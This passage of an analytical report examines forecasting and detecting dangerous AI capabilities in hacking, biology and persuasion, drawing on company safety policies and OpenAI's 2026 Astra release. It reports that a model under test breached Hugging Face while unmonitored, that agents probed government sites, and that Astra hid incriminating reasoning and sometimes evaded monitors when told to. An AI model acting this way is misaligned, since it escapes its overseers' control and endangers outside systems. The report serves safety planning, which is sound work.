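Hacking is the misuse domain with the best growth estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies the time-horizon method to cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026 it lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The February estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, covers the period since "reasoning" models appeared in late 2024, and comes from tests that limit how much text a model may process per attempt.

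Within about three months, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" the new trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a new, faster trend. A faster trend would bring distant forecast dates forward by more than near ones, while a one-off jump would bring them all forward equally.

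The first revision alone would have moved the start date in a calendar-based schedule 13 months earlier. Suppose that in November 2025 planners applied the earlier worked example to hacking, with the danger level four doublings away and safeguards that take 12 months to build. With a doubling time of 8 months, they would have planned to start work in month 20, July 2027. With the revised doubling time of 4.7 months, models would reach the danger level in month 18.8, so work would have to start in month 6.8, June 2026. Planners who read the revision in February 2026 would have had about four months left before the start date instead of 17. If the true doubling time had been 4 months, work would have had to start in March 2026, a month before Anthropic unveiled Mythos.

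Developers' forecasts about one another have been no better. Anthropic expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with cyber skills like those of Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. No model before these two had completed it. A calendar-based schedule that assumed defenders would have a head start of at least six months would have failed within weeks.

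That simulated network was small and weakly defended. AISI has since built harder ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off for the test, both models named in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Forecasters have very little to extrapolate from when results go from total failure to total success.

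### Biology

The best-documented forecast about AI and biology missed by at least five years. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports that most of them expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, after 2030. Testing then showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team.

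Models could hardly have made five years' progress in the two months after the survey closed, so the panel must have misjudged how good they already were or how hard the test was for people. In the study that introduced the test, virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialisms, and o3 scored 44%. Running the test on current models before asking for forecasts might have corrected this mistake, while better estimates of growth rates would not have.

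The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament produced a similar miss in mathematics. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In both cases, the people with the best general forecasting records expected the capability later than it arrived, though it may be unfair to judge a whole method by one surprising result.

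The median expert on the biology panel put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models and governments required DNA orders to be screened. Since o3 matched the virologists, the panel's estimates imply that the higher risk applied from April 2025 unless those safeguards were in place.

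Nobody can check that estimate in time to use it. Ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% likely at a yearly risk of 0.3% and 86% likely at 1.5%, so getting through a decade without one would barely help distinguish the two. Success on a written test also doesn't establish that an amateur with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. In biology, forecasters expected the capabilities that tests can measure to arrive much later than they did, and what matters most for the danger level is still a matter of opinion.

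### Persuasion and fraud

Researchers have no agreed scale for measuring persuasion, so they have no doubling time to forecast. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He gave no date or test, so no one can score the prediction. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories its safety framework tracks.

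Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure how many percentage points a conversation shifts people's stated opinions, which can't be converted into a known number of votes. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, but extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and changes to the instructions raised it by up to 27%. A forecast based on the growth of general capability would miss much of this increase, because a developer or propagandist could make such changes to an existing model at any time.

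Forecasts of election disruption came too early. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's annual risk survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global threat over the next two years, citing AI and the many elections ahead. That December, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

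The technology did work. In January 2024 a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden in automated calls that told New Hampshire voters to stay home. The warnings overestimated how much such tools would add to the lies that campaigns and their supporters could already spread. Meta has an interest in a reassuring answer, and neither check would detect private messages or small shifts in opinion. The evidence therefore rules out little more than a visible wave of disruption in 2024.

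OpenAI made a similar error in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but a safeguard with high running costs would have been harder to justify on the same forecast.

Fraud losses can at least be measured in dollars. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion in 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. Losses would grow by roughly a third each year and double in a little over two years, far slower than any of the software trends. But victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI, and total losses also depend on payment systems, policing and how many people report the crime. Even if losses reach $40 billion in 2027, it will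 be hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused.

### How far each error moves a date

A forecast of danger can be wrong about the doubling time of AI capabilities, the capability level at which harm begins, or how test scores translate into real-world events. There is a recent example of each error, and its size can be expressed in months.

| Error | Example | Change in the expected date |
|---|---|---|
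| Doubling time | AISI's cut from 8 months to 4.7, with danger four doublings away | 13 months earlier |
| Level at which harm begins | Danger starts with AISI's hardest network instead of its weakly defended one | Up to about 8 months later |
| Step from test to real work | Models do real work at a 33rd of the task length that benchmarks suggest | About 22 months later |

The second row uses the time between AISI's announcements, in April and December 2026, that models had broken into each network. Breaking into either network could be a sensible danger level. Criminals can do a lot of damage to small firms with poor security, while an attack on a power company would presumably require skill closer to what the harder test requires. The choice depends on which victims planners want to protect, and measuring models better won't settle it.

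The third row comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how AI performs in research inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 22 months at 131 days each. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If so, real-world ability is growing more slowly than the benchmarks imply, and the delay is longer than 22 months.

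Naam's comparison is a good reason not to take a benchmark horizon literally, but it probably overstates the delay for misuse. An employee needs AI that works reliably on the task at hand, whereas an attacker can try a thousand targets and needs only a few successes, so 80% reliability is too strict a standard for many crimes. The benchmark figures in the comparison are also partly extrapolated, because METR's tasks are too easy to measure the newest models well.

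These errors can offset one another. Planners who assumed slow growth but took test scores at face value might have reached a reasonable date by luck. Relying on this would be unwise because the sizes of the errors are unrelated and differ by domain. In hacking, forecasters have had the most trouble so far with the doubling time. In biology, they misread current ability, and for elections they overestimated how much harm would follow from capability.

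### What can be forecast well enough to plan on

Scores on established tests are fairly predictable about a year ahead. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used trends across many models. Its preferred method predicts a future model's general ability from its release date, then uses that ability to predict its score on a particular test. In February 2025, the paper forecast that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing test, by the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81% by then. That is fairly close for a forecast made 11 months earlier, although six points can reflect a large difference in ability when scores are near the top of the scale.

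Analysts have since extended the approach to time horizons. The newest models are too strong for METR's tasks, so analysts estimate each model's horizon from its score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Naam's 33-fold gap is based on such estimates. They can help planners compare one model with the next, but they have all the weaknesses of the underlying benchmarks.

Estimates of past growth rates are also reasonably reliable. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would lengthen horizons by 28% to 47%, about half a doubling at most, with little effect on the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

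Future growth rates are much less certain, and the uncertainty compounds over time. If planners don't know whether METR's 89-day or 196-day doubling time will apply, they can expect between 0.9 and 2.1 doublings over the next six months, 1.9 to 4.1 over a year, and 3.7 to 8.2 over two years. The two-year range spans 4.5 doublings, which is more than the total needed to reach the dangerous level in the earlier worked example. If growth accelerates, the range is wider still. According to METR's January 2026 note, different assumptions about acceleration in one prominent forecasting model move the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

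For software and hacking, a forecast can therefore support a fixed start date if the safeguard takes up to about a year to build and planners use the fast end of the forecast range. Official projections extend further, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, covers threats to 2028. At that distance, a forecast can help planners choose which scenarios to prepare for, but using it to set a single due date would be close to arbitrary. Given AISI's two surprises within six months, even a one-year plan for hacking needs a new estimate about every quarter.

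Forecasts are less useful for setting dates in biology. Planners can forecast scores on written tests, but the best models already outscore virologists on the most relevant one, and planners can't tell from further gains on it when amateurs will be able to succeed in a laboratory. For persuasion, planners have no basis for setting dates from capability forecasts until researchers agree on what to measure. They can still set dates for other reasons, such as an upcoming election.

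## Can tests detect a dangerous capability in time?

Where forecasts are too uncertain to set dates, as in biology, planners have to rely on triggers. A trigger helps only if somebody notices soon enough that a model has reached the alert level. The detection lag is the time it takes to wait for the next test, run it, interpret the result and make a decision.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of better fine-tuning, prompting and tools. The company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. A capability that appeared just after one assessment could therefore wait six months for the next and another month for a decision, a total lag of roughly seven months, compared with the four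 months allowed in the worked example.

The six-month limit is a calendar rule inside a trigger-based policy. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no metric for how much they added to a model's abilities.

### Test intervals and alert levels in company policies

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of 12 company policies address how often to test. Google DeepMind comes closest to tying the capability level that triggers an alert to the time between tests. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses an "alert threshold" to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next assessment. The longer the wait between assessments, the lower the threshold has to be. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold. When a model reaches the threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical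 level, and they may reset the threshold if the model is still far away.

| Policy | When the developer tests or reports | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | After a fourfold rise, or 6 months of other improvements | Model must be unlikely to reach the danger level without surprising advances |
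| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and after material gains in later versions | Enough to last until the next assessment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, and an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Argued case by case |

The newer policies contain fewer numbers. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, and it now asks for strong arguments about risk instead. This is more honest than setting a buffer nobody can measure, but outsiders can check a number more easily than an argument. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, a lapse no one could have reported if the policy had set no deadline.

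Other companies' policies are even vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores cover companies' written policies, which may differ from what they do. Vague thresholds probably lengthen the detection lag, because staff have to agree on what the threshold means as well as on what the test found.

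### How often to test

Maintenance engineers have a rule for inspecting parts that show wear before they fail. The interval between inspections must be shorter than the warning time minus the response time. For AI, the response runs from the start of a test to a working safeguard:

test interval < warning time − (time to test, interpret and decide + build time)

In the worked example, growth takes 24 months to cross the buffer when the doubling time D is 8 months. If testers and managers need one month and the safeguard takes 12 months to build, tests can be up to 11 months apart. When D is 4 months, the warning time is 12 months and the response takes 13, so no testing interval is short enough. Testing every six months instead of every three, as Anthropic chose to do in October 2024, raises the shortest doubling time at which this trigger gives enough warning from 5.3 months to 6.3.

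The rule is much easier to meet when the safeguard is already finished. With D at 8 months and a buffer of only one doubling, testing every six months is still frequent enough, because the wait for the next test and the decision together take seven of the eight months available.

The rule assumes that every test works. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of missing a capability that has passed the alert level. In the worked example with D at 8 months, quarterly testing gives developers three tests that could catch the capability in time, and if the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is about 3%. Testing every six months guarantees only one such test, so the risk stays at 30%. But if a test misses a capability because it measures the wrong thing, it will probably miss it again next quarter, and testing more often won't help.

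### False alarms and delay

Testers can make a trigger more sensitive by lowering the score at which it fires, but it will then fire more often for harmless models. Statisticians studied this trade-off for factories, where inspectors want to notice quickly that a machine has gone wrong without stopping the line for every faulty item. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total. Each result that suggests trouble raises the total, each reassuring result lowers it, though never below zero, and an alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, there are fewer false alarms, but real problems take longer to detect.

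Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no method can do better in the worst case than an average delay of roughly

delay in tests ≈ ln(A) / I

and that Page's method achieves it. A is the average number of tests between false alarms, and I is the information per test, or how strongly an average result points to danger once the danger is there. If scores follow a bell curve, and a dangerous model scores one standard deviation higher than a safe one on average, I is 0.5. If the gap is two standard deviations, I is 2.

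Suppose developers will accept one false alarm in every 100 tests. With I at 0.5, they need about nine tests to detect the change, which takes more than two years at one test a quarter. With I at 2, they need about two tests, or roughly seven months. Accepting one false alarm in every 10 tests would only halve the delay, while doubling the gap between safe and dangerous scores would cut it to a quarter.

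The formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for calculating a real lag. It assumes that the danger appears suddenly, but AI capability mostly rises gradually, so later tests should give clearer signals. It also assumes that each test provides new evidence. A developer can raise I by running several different tests at once, but repeating similar questions adds little.

The worst case is a saturated test, on which harmless and dangerous models both score close to full marks. I is then near zero, and the delay in detection has no limit. The developer can keep testing every quarter and learn almost nothing about whether its models have become dangerous.

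### How Anthropic's trigger fired in May 2025

Anthropic's decision to switch on its ASL-3 protections is the best-documented case of a misuse trigger firing. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's policy required it to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

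Anthropic could make that case for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but not for its next major model, Claude Opus 4. Its *System card* (2025) describes tests that included trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, experts' attempts to get dangerous help from it, virology tasks and questions about weapons. When Anthropic activated the protections, it reported that Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some of these tasks, which are meant to approximate weapons work. It later explained that, because of this improvement, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop weapons.

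Anthropic applied the ASL-3 measures to Opus 4 without claiming that the model was dangerous. It ruled out a need for the next, stricter level of protection, kept testing, and said it might remove or adjust the measures if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Anthropic said the measures were narrowly aimed at blocking extended help with a whole weapons project, rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Besides the filters, the company set up wider monitoring and paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy files as large as the weights.

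The episode is good evidence that a switch-on trigger can work, because the protections were ready on launch day. It is much weaker evidence that tests can detect danger, because nobody established whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. In February 2026, nine months after the launch, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. By July, Anthropic had promised to maintain or improve the protections, so the provisional measure had become a standing one, although nobody had settled whether the model had reached the threshold.

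If a trigger fires too early, users put up with the filter's mistakes for longer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% because too many of them stopped legitimate work. Anthropic continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Blocking a harmless question is a different kind of error from triggering safeguards for a harmless model, but triggering them too early prolongs the wrongful blocking.

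### The gap between showing low risk and showing high risk

Tests become less informative once models pass most of them, as Anthropic found after May 2025. In February 2026 the company wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

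Anthropic did not name the trial. It may have been the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published six days earlier as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. But Karnofsky still described the results of Anthropic's trial as forthcoming, so the two may be different studies.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone through five laboratory tasks that together modelled the skills for making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions. They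 were taught only safety and, beforehand, the basics of using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap, 69% against 55%, narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

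Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that few people had finished. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have somewhat reduced a novice's chances of success or more than doubled them.

The trial was too small for the question because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a result of "no significant difference" was likely even if AI helped a good deal.

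The 5.2% is hard to compare with the tripwire that Karnofsky proposed in 2024, a chance of perhaps 10% that a malicious amateur succeeds. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%, which includes the tripwire. The conditions also differed. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project, which made success easier, but they had eight weeks instead of six months and could use AI only during sessions, which made it harder.

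For a trigger, the time the study took matters as much as its result. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication, not counting the months of preparation. In the worked example with D at 8 months, a trigger based on such a trial would leave four months for the test interval after allowing for the 12-month build, so researchers would have to start a new trial every four months, before the previous one's results were out. If D is 4 months, the trial and the build take longer than the whole warning time. A trial like this is better suited to checking what the results of quick tests mean, or to deciding whether to relax a safeguard already running, than to serving as the trigger.

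### Why tests can underestimate a model

A test shows what a model did for one group of testers, and attackers may get more out of it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Hong and colleagues saw a similar problem among ordinary users. In their study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, although doing so might have helped with practical work. They warn against treating their results as the worst case, since people are getting better at using AI and newer tools are built for biology.

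Developers try to correct for this by testing versions of their models that haven't been trained to refuse, and by giving them tools and extra computing time. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic also required testers to leave a margin for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make after the test, using the company's fine-tuning service or stolen weights. Anthropic acknowledged that the effects of such improvements were very hard to estimate.

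An existing model can therefore cross the alert level without any new release. A developer that tests only new models would miss the change, so there is good reason to keep a calendar rule for retesting. Models also increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that they may do so more often than the company believes, and lists this among the limits of its assessment of misaligned behaviour.

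### Pressure on the people who decide

The last part of the detection lag depends on people who may have reasons to delay. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the May 2025 policy, they had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing a model, but did not need approval from either.

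The next thresholds after ASL-3 covered help for state weapons programmes and a dramatic speed-up of AI research. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed either one, the policy then in force would have required it to pause or slow down alone, which could have greatly damaged the company. Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, saw little public benefit to justify that damage, and in February 2026 described feeling enormous pressure to find that the models lacked these capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made an unreasonable call.

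This is one insider's account, and Karnofsky wrote it to defend dropping the requirement, so he had a reason to stress the harm the requirement did. But the account is also awkward for an employee to give, and it fits Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections without proof that it needed them, and they added moderate computing costs but let the company keep selling its model. A pause would have cost far more. Triggers are therefore likely to be least reliable where the response is most expensive, which is often where safeguards matter most.

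Developers can also relieve the pressure by changing the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic defined its higher weapons threshold as substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes. By July 2026 it had redefined the threshold as the ability to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19 without recruiting one. The new wording describes a more concrete threat, but it looks harder for a model to meet. Anthropic publishes a log of such changes. When a company doesn't, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

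Independent reviewers would help, but few policies provide for them. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The July 2026 policy requires Anthropic to seek a full outside review if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the company has cut important information from the public report. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Crossing a weapons threshold does not by itself require an outside review.

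### Firing on "cannot rule out"

Much of this difficulty disappears if a trigger fires when developers can no longer show that a model is safe, rather than when they can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic used this rule for Opus 4. Ambiguous test results then bring the safeguard forward. Saturated tests, for example, cannot prove that a model is dangerous, but developers can no longer use them to argue that it is safe, so the trigger fires. Managers who want to avoid the safeguard have to produce evidence of safety themselves.

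Even with this rule, staff may still feel pressure to accept a weak argument that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But at the launch of Opus 4.5, it had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Comparing a new model with an old one is much easier than deciding whether it has crossed an ambiguous line, so a developer has less room to avoid publishing the report.

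One drawback of the rule is that it produces more false alarms. Anthropic had foreseen in its policy that there might be a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk. During such a period, users and developers bear the burden of a safeguard that may be unnecessary. That burden is reasonable when the safeguard is a narrow filter, but not when it stops a company's work.

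A company that acts because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability also has weak evidence for persuading anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it conceded that its own uncertainty made a "weak external case" for action across the industry. Karnofsky expected developers to spend a long time unable to show that risk was low before they could convince a broad audience that it was high. He thought a company that stopped work alone in the meantime would seem to be crying wolf. Uncertainty may be enough for a company to switch on its own filters, but a government that has to impose burdens on every developer will probably want stronger evidence.

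### Hacking, biology and persuasion compared

These problems are worst in biology. Hacking is easier to test because researchers can build computer networks for the model to attack, like the ones AISI uses. These tests need no volunteers, and it is clear whether the model has broken in. Persuasion tests need people, but they are safe to run on a large scale, as the 2025 experiment with nearly 77,000 participants showed.

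| Domain | Most direct practical test | What takes the time | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Model attacks a simulated network | Building networks hard enough for new models | Which real targets are as weak as the simulated one |
| Biology | Novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI | Weeks of practical work, then months of analysis | Whether success at separate tasks would carry over to a weapon |
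| Persuasion | People talk to a model and then report their opinions | Recruiting and questioning participants | How far changed opinions change behaviour, and how much change is dangerous |

For hacking, developers could test every new model and even repeat the tests monthly, so the detection lag can be short. The main risk is saturation, because once every new model can break into a test network, the test no longer distinguishes between them. For biology, quick tests can show that a model is weak, but once models pass them, developers have to choose between a slow trial and the "cannot rule out" rule. For persuasion, a test can measure an effect quite precisely, but researchers have not agreed on what level is dangerous, so the result may not show whether to act.

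Company policies don't follow this order. In May 2025 Anthropic still listed hacking as a capability to watch, without a threshold, partly because defenders might use the same skills. It left persuasion off the list because it considered the subject not yet well enough understood. The four thresholds in its July 2026 policy still don't cover hacking or persuasion. Google DeepMind has critical levels for all three domains, which it calls cyber, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic's misuse thresholds are therefore in the domain where a direct test is slowest and hardest to interpret, and it has none for hacking, where a test could give the quickest and clearest answer.

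## What happens when a trigger fires before the safeguard is ready?

A quick, clear test is of limited use if it detects the danger before the safeguard is ready. OpenAI was in roughly this position in August 2026 with a new model, Astra. It paused some of the work, spent about four weeks strengthening its protections, and released the model with its strongest hacking functions restricted.

### The threshold that Astra reached

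OpenAI published its if-then policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version requires a model that reaches "High" capability to have safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

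OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level for hacking. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI tested Astra over a few days in early August. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI therefore went from test results to a decision in days, while Anthropic's policy allowed a month. OpenAI used the same "cannot rule out" rule that Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4.

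| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model that it treated as High for hacking |
| July | Began a two-week pause in some training after a security incident |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
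| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Paused training of its latest models again |

In the July incident, an OpenAI model under test breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The article reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

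An accidental breach set off OpenAI's first pause, a two-week halt, before any test had put Astra near the trigger's threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the pause followed the breach, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July. OpenAI's 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives both the breach and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. The trigger itself stopped the Astra work that fell short of the new rules, and it probably helped to keep the large run on hold.

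### Confirming the result while building

Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI gathered stronger evidence about Astra while working on the safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

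OpenAI gained 25 days by acting on the provisional result. If it had waited for confirmation to start work, it would have had to release the model about 25 days later or with weaker protections. The test had also saturated almost immediately, and OpenAI got a useful answer only because its staff could write a harder one within weeks.

### What OpenAI had before the trigger

OpenAI had some protection of every kind before it tested Astra, but the coverage was uneven.

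| Purpose | With GPT-5.6 and earlier models | Added or extended for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping misuse by users | Trained refusals, automatic filters, and later checks for abusive accounts | Stronger refusals, stricter limits for high-risk accounts, and checks across several conversations |
| Catching unauthorised actions by models | Monitoring of the highest-risk internal uses and training runs | Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including for customers |
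| Containing models during development | Isolated test environments that a model could still escape | Stronger isolation, tighter network limits, and continual simulated attacks |

The misuse safeguards were closest to ready. OpenAI had improved them with each release since February, so for Astra it was upgrading a working system. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would get past the refusals at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the filters and account checks might still stop an attempt that the model didn't refuse.

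OpenAI had done less to prepare for dangers during development. It had monitored internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, but not all the training and testing in which models used tools. On 18 August, OpenAI described a new system that starts with small detectors, which read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and are expected to stop the activity if they can't.

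This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, though the share varies a good deal between tasks. That is less than 20% of OpenAI's total computing costs, but a company would still hesitate to accept this cost based on a distant forecast, which helps explain why OpenAI had not already applied such monitoring everywhere.

OpenAI had about six months' warning, though. It released its first High model in February and could not rule out a Critical one in August. It spent the months between improving the safeguards that High models needed at release. The framework had also stated for more than a year that a Critical model would need safeguards during development, but OpenAI still had to rush those. A lower threshold therefore works as an alert level only if reaching it starts work on the safeguards for the next one, and the framework's "High" rule did not clearly require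 that.

The upgrade also took longer than the dates suggest. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stages of training. No developer could have added those improvements in four weeks. In June 2025, the company had likewise announced its preparations while its models were still approaching the High threshold for biology. Like Anthropic with its ASL-3 filters, OpenAI met its thresholds mostly with work it had started earlier.

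The finished system also had problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its visible reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Without such instructions, it broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The monitoring probably protected OpenAI reasonably well in September, but later models may weaken it further, and a developer who treats such a safeguard as finished would again be unprepared.

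### The restricted release

The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 7 August that the company needed "a little longer to do this safely". OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement. Nobody outside the company knows when Astra would otherwise have come out, so the trigger may have delayed the release by more or less than that.

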